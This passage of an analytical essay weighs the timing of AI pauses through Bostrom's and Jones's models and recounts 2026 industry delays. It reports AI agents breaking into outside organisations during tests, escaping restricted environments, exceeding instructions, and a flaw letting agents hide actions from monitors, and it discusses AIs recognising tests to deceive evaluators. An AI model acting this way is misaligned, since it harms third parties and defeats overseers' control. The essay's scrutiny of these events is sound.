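He also considers that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the wait would drop from 3.7 years to 1.7. Further improvements would shorten the wait by less and less. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, it would still be worth waiting about five months, because safety work in that time would improve people's chances of reaching it.

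Many people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics. This lengthens the waits without changing the overall pattern.

### A short pause near the end

In his more detailed models, Bostrom divides the wait for full deployment into two phases, before and after researchers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with the work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years, then a long period in which little improves.

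The rule from the worked example shows why this favours a short pause. While k is 2, so the risk falls by about 86% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk reaches 1.2%. Once k has dropped to 0.05, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 33%. Developers whose system had a 5% risk should therefore keep working on it during the period of rapid progress and launch it when progress slows. Bostrom finds that, for a wide range of assumptions, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

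If developers can also choose how quickly to reach the final stage, the best strategy in the model is often to hurry there so that the rapid safety gains start sooner. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Pachocki's case for training stronger models soon is similar, but his reason was defence.

This advice assumes that the system is harmless until its developers launch it. That assumption is doubtful, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, long before any release. If keeping a finished system in a laboratory carried a 5% annual chance that it would escape and kill everyone, the annual risk of death while waiting would be three times the usual 2.5%. The best pause would then be shorter, and there would be less to gain from reaching that stage early. The advice also requires researchers to be willing and able to pause just when the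 system is most valuable.

### Letting test results decide

Bostrom's last model has no fixed launch date. When the system is first built, its developers think its risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They revise their estimate after every result and launch once they expect no further net benefit from waiting. They launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, whereas the length of a fixed pause doesn't depend on test results.

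These tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at telling a moderate risk from a lower one. If the risk stayed the same in every test, a system with a 10% risk would pass five in a row 59% of the time, one with a 20% risk 33% of the time, and one with an 80% risk about once in 3,000 attempts.

The model also assumes that the AI being tested does not deceive its testers. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment or its intelligence, and that current AI models already show signs of the awareness this would require. He was criticising Amodei's claim that everyone would know if such a system existed, but the point applies equally to these tests.

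Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Safe systems pass every test. Nine in ten dangerous ones eventually fail one, but the rest recognise every test and behave well. Then the chance that a system is dangerous never falls below about 9%, however many tests it passes. Researchers could reduce that figure only with a different kind of evidence, for example by examining how the system works internally.

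Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans based on the results. A company that has already announced a launch date may learn a great deal from testing without making its release any safer.

### How a badly designed pause can do harm

Bostrom thinks a well-timed pause could help but a bad one could be worse than none. If governments imposed a pause too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause later, when it mattered. Vague rules might keep staff busy with paperwork while the real dangers remained. Research might move to less careful countries, or to military projects if the rules exempted national security.

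Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause in training. When the pause ended, developers could suddenly train much stronger systems, and society would have had no experience with the models in between. A pause could even become permanent, and enforcing one worldwide might require a dangerous degree of government control.

These harms depend on how a pause is designed. A leading developer that uses its lead for extra safety work needs no new enforcement body, and its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government ban can last longer but is more likely to outlast its purpose. Allowing development only when a system meets safety standards might be better than a ban in theory, but Bostrom thinks sufficiently precise standards could be hard to write. He also suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors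 checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

He doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are, and some are unlikely to occur together. A pause that research easily escapes, for example, probably wouldn't end AI development for ever. The list is a better argument for designing a pause carefully than against pausing. Two of his concerns also conflict. A fixed end date would stop a pause from becoming permanent, but a pause that ends when the tests go well responds better to evidence. A law could address both concerns by ending the pause on a set date unless officials publish new evidence for extending it.

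### Would greater wealth justify the risk?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

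1% × the value of a year of life < 10%,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of annual consumption. People should therefore stop when that multiple reaches 10.

The value of a year of life, as a multiple of annual consumption, rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure with γ. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, people should stop developing AI when the multiple reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times today's level, and the chance of extinction along the way is about one in three. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, by which time people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start, whether γ is 1 or 2.

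In his second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI and takes the whole extinction risk immediately. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. "Unlimited wealth" means infinite consumption from the first day.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | The same, and the death rate halves | Unlimited wealth | The same, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
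| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because money can improve anyone's life only so much. Longer lives justify much larger risks. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so a person can trade one chance of dying directly against another.

Longer lives are also why Bostrom's threshold is so high. Jones assumes that AI would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, whereas Bostrom assumes that it would multiply people's remaining years by 35. If it only doubled them, the acceptable risk under Bostrom's simplest formula would be 50%. Jones's figures are lower mainly because he discounts the future by 1% a year. Both results suggest that an AI that made people rich but didn't help them live longer would justify very little risk of extinction.

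Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety work, and that it may be best to delay AI until the risk stops falling. Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of pausing for such work. According to a correction from August 2025, its code had contained an error, and the fixed version favors a pause in some cases. Even whether a model favors a pause can therefore depend on details that few readers will check.

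### Making safety work faster instead

A delay reduces risk only through the work people do during it. Jones (2025) asks in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* how much that work is worth. American officials value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of them.

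Jones's main example assumes a 1% extinction risk over ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of this risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year. In most of the cases he tries, spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. The assumed effectiveness of the spending is a guess, and safety research might not be able to absorb such sums quickly.

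Faster safety work also eases the trade-off between speed and delay. In the worked example, doubling the pace of safety work, k, from 0.25 to 0.5 would raise a person's chance of surviving the wait and the launch from 84% to 89% and slightly shorten the best wait. That 5-point gain is larger than the 4 points the person gets from waiting three years at the original pace.

### Do people who don't exist yet count?

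Häggström is surprised that Bostrom focuses on people alive today, because Bostrom's earlier work on the quadrillions of people who might live in the distant future helped found longtermism, the view that their interests should strongly influence what we do now. In 2003 Bostrom showed that, if those future people count, even a very long delay can be justified when it makes extinction less likely.

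Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because he thinks it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then deny having recommended it. Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy. But he also writes, without that qualification, that the appropriate comparison is surgery, not Russian roulette, and readers are more likely to remember that comparison than the formulas.

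He has told critics that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it could be part of a more complicated ethics, and that philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it. He also argues that governments already act more as if they serve living citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever exist.

That is a fair description of most budgets, but it doesn't justify ignoring future people completely. Someone who gives them even a little weight might accept the 7-point loss in the worked example to reduce the chance of human extinction from about 10% to 3%.

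The formulas also treat a given chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of people. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Under his simplest model, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people would therefore be worthwhile if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept such a launch. Yet a 96% chance of killing everyone seems even worse to anyone who cares about what happens after us, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Jones concedes that many people wouldn't treat the two as equivalent, and that this could justify more caution than his figures suggest. Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not.

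Counting future people doesn't always favour caution, though. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future welfare gets more weight, but only if AI doesn't reduce mortality. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because many future generations would also live longer. But this figure, like the 97% figure, is for a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If AI could bring the same benefits 20 years later at a much lower risk, almost all of those generations would still receive them.

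Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments don't need to settle this dispute before they act, because the usual cost-benefit analysis, which concerns living citizens, already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They also object that one prominent longtermist argument would justify reducing extinction risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which a democratic government couldn't accept. This leaves open how long a delay should be, but it means that someone can support serious precautions without caring about the far future.

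### Who decides on the operation?

A patient chooses surgery for herself, but launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, whether or not they agreed. Häggström criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would refuse to risk an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people's answers would probably depend on how the question was worded.

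There is good reason to ask for more agreement before a launch than before a delay, because most people could still choose later after a delay but not after a failed launch. Still, nobody agreed to the present death rate, and a dying patient could complain that a cautious majority was denying her only chance.

Voters' interests would also conflict. By the rule in the worked example, someone with a 10% annual chance of dying should want an immediate launch, when the risk of catastrophe is still 20%. A healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% annual chance of dying should want to wait about 17 years. Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier.

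The opposite conclusion follows if people have had a full life by about 70 and gain little from further years. The young would then have more to lose, and their interests would favour waiting. Bostrom doubts that view because illness makes many people's last years unattractive, and the technology is supposed to cure illness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

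People also care about their families. Bostrom thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But Häggström also cares about generations who aren't yet born, and they have no living relatives whose interests would offset theirs.

### What if superintelligence doesn't cure ageing?

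The high thresholds depend on people living very long lives after a successful launch. If a launch added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left on average, the maximum acceptable risk under Bostrom's simplest formula would be 33% instead of 97%. If it neither lengthened nor improved lives, no risk would be worth taking.

Doubts about whether the cure would arrive lower the threshold less than one might expect. If a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing 1,400-year lives, and people otherwise lived as long as they do now, the average would be 176 years and the threshold 77%. The possible gain is so large that it dominates the calculation even when it is unlikely. Many people reasonably distrust such calculations, because a small change in a speculative number can outweigh everything they know with more confidence.

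The 77% would be the same if the cure were certain to arrive but reached only one person in ten, perhaps because it was expensive. The other nine would then face the danger and gain nothing. Bostrom discusses in detail how the interests of old or poor people differ, but in his models everyone who survives the launch lives longer.

Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. If other treatments reduced the death rate to one in 1,400 a year during the wait, the best wait in the worked example would increase from 3 years to 17. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify much longer delays, and suggests that weaker AI might help develop them. He calculates what would happen if they arrived but doesn't estimate how likely that is. That likelihood could change his conclusion more than several of the refinements he models in detail.

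His models also treat death as the worst outcome. A failed launch might instead leave people alive under a permanent dictatorship or in inescapable suffering. Assigning such outcomes a negative value would make the optimal delay longer, because safety work would then prevent something worse than an early death.

### From one launch to many releases

Bostrom admits that there may never be a single moment when someone launches superintelligence. He thinks his reasoning should still apply to a gradual process, which may be true of the general trade-off but not of the numbers.

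A risk threshold set for a single release can't be applied to each release in a series. If a company accepted a 9% risk of catastrophe at each of ten releases, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 61%. Releases also affect each other, since using one model can reveal faults that its developer fixes in the next, and a delay might be worthwhile mainly because of what it changes later.

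The benefits of release also differ, because an ordinary product such as Heron would not end ageing. Releasing it a month late therefore doesn't lead to 170,000 avoidable deaths a day. The late release might not even delay superintelligence by a month, because the developer can keep using Heron to build its successor.

A developer can still use the method with figures for its own product. Suppose releasing Heron a month earlier would save 1,000 lives through better diagnoses, and the release has a small chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. An extra month of testing is then worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than one in 10,000. No test could reliably measure such a small change, so the developer would have to judge whether the month's work was likely to find and repair a serious fault, which depends on what the staff planned to do with the time.

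## What have developers done when speed and safety conflicted?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days, and sometimes less than a week, to evaluate its most powerful models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless and thought this was a time for more caution. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

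OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority, and pointed to its automated tools and its tests of "near final" models. Both can save time without weakening the tests, because a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and evaluators who start on a near-final version don't have to wait for training to end. The two figures may also measure different things. ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"* describes GPT-4's six months as the time spent testing between the end of training and release, whereas the newer figure is how long individual testers had. A company could test a model for months and still give an outside expert only the last week.

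But some of a tester's work is hard to speed up. If it took a week to attack a safeguard, report how the attack got through and wait for a repair, a tester could do this 26 times in six months but only once in a week, however many automated tests ran in between. Tests on a near-final model can also miss faults introduced in the last stretch of training. OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of faster routine tests, but a poor one of giving testers only a week to look for unfamiliar dangers.

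The argument in 2025 was about the last step before a public launch. In 2026 several serious incidents happened before that step.

### Break-ins during testing

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it didn't intend to release publicly. One of them later drove the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected an intruder about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own AI was responsible.

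Delaying launch could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had no plans to launch the model. The precautions that mattered were around the training and test machines. A company that judged its caution by the months between training and sale would have missed the danger.

Other developers had the same problem as OpenAI. KTVU's list of incidents includes Anthropic, which reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta's Muse model broke into another company during a cybersecurity test. Gemini broke into three companies in May, which Google disclosed in September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

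These cases show that testing can itself cause harm, but they probably exaggerate how much of AI's total harm will come before release. A test of hacking ability gives a model the skill and the instruction to attack something, so break-ins are unusually likely during such tests.

### OpenAI's August pause

After the break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then brought back a more limited and secure way for them to run code.

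On 18 August, OpenAI also announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs gave it more evidence that its safeguards worked and its models behaved as intended. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed at a briefing that it was tightening its standards as models improved, not simply reacting to the break-in. Both explanations can be true, but the difference affects how far to trust the company's own warning systems. Those systems worked if OpenAI would have paused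 on the evidence about Astra alone, but not if it took harm to an outside party to make the company act. Outsiders can't tell which is the case, because the break-in and the evidence about Astra came within weeks of each other.

The pause fixed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had focused on staff use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It monitors every use of Astra with tools.

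### The September pause

On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI described its hardened research environments, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, but the timing suggests the August work left important weaknesses. A two-week pause can give a developer enough time to install a safeguard but not enough to find out whether it works.

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, but it didn't set a date. Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission.

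OpenAI first disclosed the length of the pause on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the passage quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI therefore announced the restart 22 days after it happened.

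Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. In some cases the agents succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, and the company made repairs. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the error in February without realising it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they have now released one, which also helps many people who have never used an OpenAI product.

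This is the clearest public example of a pause producing information that could change a decision. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A stronger model might exploit a harder route, so the check will need repeating with each new generation of models.

### A launch that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against its tendency to act without authorisation. Customers pay partly for persistence in a model that works alone, but persistence also makes the model more likely to look for a way around an obstacle that someone put there deliberately.

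Beaumont reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. The company's tests stopped an update to a flagship model, which is evidence against critics' common assumption that a company's tests can never stop a product it wants to sell. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, so OpenAI also had a political reason to look careful. But that reason alone doesn't explain the decision, since OpenAI could have looked careful with less sacrifice by announcing a new policy.

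GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale 50 days later. OpenAI may have fixed the fault by then, or may have decided that the fault mattered less than it first thought. Jain's statement to the press gave no score or threshold, so readers couldn't use it to check whether the later model passed the test the earlier one had failed.

Sometimes a government makes the decision instead of the developer. A US directive interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 soon after Anthropic released it in June, and GPT-5.6 also came under government limits. Anthropic had already judged Fable safe enough to sell, so the directive overrode the company's judgement. An interruption is easy to confirm because customers lose access on a particular day, but its effect on safety is much less obvious, particularly if those customers can switch to a similar model from another company.

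### What did Anthropic delay?

On 30 November Anthropic disclosed several delays at once, and many headlines reported them as one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week pause in the release of Anthropic's latest model, but the six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic hasn't started to train. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports the two delays separately.

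Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Dario Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

The release pause applies to existing models. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse filters weren't good enough for more capable systems. He gave no end date, only the condition that the filters improve. Anthropic had separately limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

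If Anthropic had developed Heron, it would be withholding the finished model from the public until its filters improved, to protect people from Heron's users. It would also be starting Heron's successor six weeks late, to give staff time to secure that model before anyone could misuse or steal it. Amodei did not promise that Heron would go on sale in January, though someone who thought both delays concerned the same model might expect it to.

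Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering, filed on 26 October, supports the account of the training delay. According to the passage quoted by Tech Trenches, the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to improve protection against theft of the weights. That is consistent with the essay's "at least six weeks", but the passage doesn't mention alignment, which the essay gives as a second reason.

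Anthropic disclosed the training delay in its prospectus before November began, so it didn't miss a November start and then relabel the slip as a safety measure. It could still have known in October that it would miss the date for another reason, such as late chips. The blog Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing about the announcement, accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The blog quotes the prospectus only on the training delay, so this evidence doesn't extend to the release hold.

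The exact length is harder to establish. A move from November to January could mean a delay of about five to 13 weeks, depending on the exact dates. Amodei's minimum of six weeks rules out only the shortest delays in that range.

### How Anthropic used the time

A delay is more convincing if the company changes what its staff do. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, Mathur reports. A hundred people working for six weeks do about 11.5 person-years of work, though some will spend part of that time learning an unfamiliar job.

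The autumn move is separate from an earlier reassignment. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, and it later cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Fortune (2026). Adding the two groups together could count some people twice. The autumn move may slow new models more than the earlier one, because it draws on the people who build them.

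Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing some outside software with its own. It is also improving its training data and will assess important new algorithms for safety before using them. Amodei says staff have found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a scale he describes as typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

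In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out. The training delay has the same problem. Anthropic can extend it after January, but Amodei's promise depends on whether he is satisfied with the progress, which two equally honest executives could judge differently.

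### Releases continued

The pauses had little immediate effect on what customers could buy. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the August pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that isn't a strong source. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on one index of coding agents.

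Everything Anthropic is selling this quarter arrived on time, as one would expect even if it had really delayed pretraining, but Tech Trenches treats this as a reason to doubt the company's caution. In the fast schedule for Heron, the public gets the model six months after pretraining begins. A company that starts its next model six weeks late can therefore keep selling and updating its current ones for months before the delay shows. By then, so many other things will have affected the schedule that nobody outside the company will be able to identify the delay.

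The releases are harder to reconcile with the hold on new frontier models. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the hold was recent. His statement is consistent with the releases if the hold started after 9 November or covers only models stronger than Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Without a start date or a list of the models, the public can't tell how much Anthropic is holding back.

Because of Google's four releases, the restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn didn't amount to a general slowdown in public releases. The four releases don't show that Google skipped its tests. A company can test several models at once, and Trager thought iterative deployment worked best with frequent small updates.

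### What did the delays cost?

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is small for a company that City AM described as worth $300 billion more than a year earlier, but the estimate leaves out the largest costs, the engineers' time and the research that OpenAI postponed.

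Amodei measures what Anthropic loses from a delay by how much of its lead over competitors it gives up. By his account, American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest rival, and between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to 12 months.

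Those shares are probably too high, because they assume the company makes no progress while it waits. Researchers can still improve the data and algorithms for the next run, so a delayed run may start from a better position. If half of Anthropic's usual progress came from work that continued during the delay, the loss would be closer to three weeks. But the people Anthropic reassigned are no longer doing that work. METR also estimates that the company is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, so each week of delay loses more progress.

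Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, but Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close, which obliged index funds to buy the shares. The rise therefore doesn't show whether investors expected the delay to cost little, bring good publicity or make no difference. Anthropic had already warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

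### What can outsiders confirm?

The table sets out the main voluntary delays in 2026 and the public evidence for each.

| Delay | Stage | Stated reason | Length | Evidence available outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber ability | Two weeks | OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use | A research model's access to the internet | 11 days | OpenAI's statements, including a late notice of the restart |
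| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Unauthorised behaviour | GPT-6.2 followed after 50 days | The model didn't go on sale |
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining | Security and alignment | At least six weeks | The prospectus and Amodei's essay |
| Anthropic's release hold | General release | Inadequate misuse filters | Until they improve | Amodei's essay |

Delays are easier to see at later stages. Anyone could notice that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't on sale, but only people with access to OpenAI's machines could have watched training stop in September. The July break-in came from a model in training, so the delays most relevant to that kind of danger are also the hardest to observe.

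As Tech Trenches complains, nobody outside Anthropic saw its original date for pretraining. Without that date, outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. Training runs also slip for ordinary reasons, and a company can then describe the slip as caution. thezvi makes a similar point about Anthropic's record. He writes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious.

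Even a confirmed delay may have achieved nothing, though outsiders have had a little more success in checking this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

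Outsiders sometimes can't tell whose model caused an incident. When the evaluator Transluce found that AI agents had tried to break into a Canadian government website, it saw tactics like those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to them. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations mostly depend on OpenAI to find such activity in its own records and tell them about it.

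Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in September that the summer's temporary slowdowns were "a good first step". He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought companies still weren't using the extra time to introduce serious preventative controls. OpenAI's work before its October restart partly addresses his concern about controls, but does not make pacing across the frontier more predictable or verifiable.

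A company could make its next delay easier to check without publishing its plans by giving an evaluator a dated copy of its training schedule and the security and alignment tests it expects the model or its surroundings to pass. It would have to do this before deciding to delay, since a plan handed over afterwards would prove very little. The evaluator could later compare the schedule with computing records and announce how long the delay lasted and whether the test results had improved. Anthropic already has staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company, so it could try this without building a new institution.

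## Can developers slow down when rivals may not?

A developer that delays Heron to make it safer may be overtaken by a less careful rival. The rival's model would then be released first, and the delay might have protected nobody. Because of this worry, some people who want caution also want speed. How serious the worry is depends on how close the rivals are, how they would respond to a delay, and whether anyone can hold all developers to the same rules.

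### How a race wears away precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

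A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, capability usually matters more than skimping on safety.

Suppose there are n teams, and none knows how capable it or any other team is. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

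s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more hostility therefore mean fewer precautions.

If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead. A second team that is behind by Δ can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It would then be taking a bigger risk of disaster, and unless it is very hostile it may prefer to let the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of

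s = Δ ÷ e,

again up to a maximum of 1. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ at 2.

| Teams | Hostility | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances to compensate, and a leader that can see a close rival skimps on safety to stay ahead. But when capability matters little and hostility between teams is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

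More teams can also lower the risk if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With μ at 5 and hostility at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, there is one race and only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026, several companies' AI systems broke into other organisations, although no company had won such a race. The teams in the model also know exactly how much danger each precaution removes. A real team that underestimates the danger would take fewer precautions than the formulas imply, even with no rivals.

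### Must a careful developer stay in front?

The second formula partly supports the claim that careful developers should lead, since a leader has time for more precautions than a company with a rival close behind. But a company that uses its whole lead to get further ahead is no safer than a reckless one, so a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to take those precautions.

Amodei adds that a leading developer can influence its rivals. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in those practices.

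There is some evidence for this. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Anthropic committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI promised to do the same. But neither company has fully carried out that promise, which suggests that announcements spread more easily than the expensive work behind them. A practice that attracts good engineers may even make a company faster, but leaving chips idle for six weeks probably has no similar benefit to make up for the lost time.

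Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence over others but also accelerates the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that its best practices are still far from adequate. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. The race model can't settle this dispute because it assumes that each team's capability is fixed and that nobody speeds up in response to a rival.

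### Spending the lead over China

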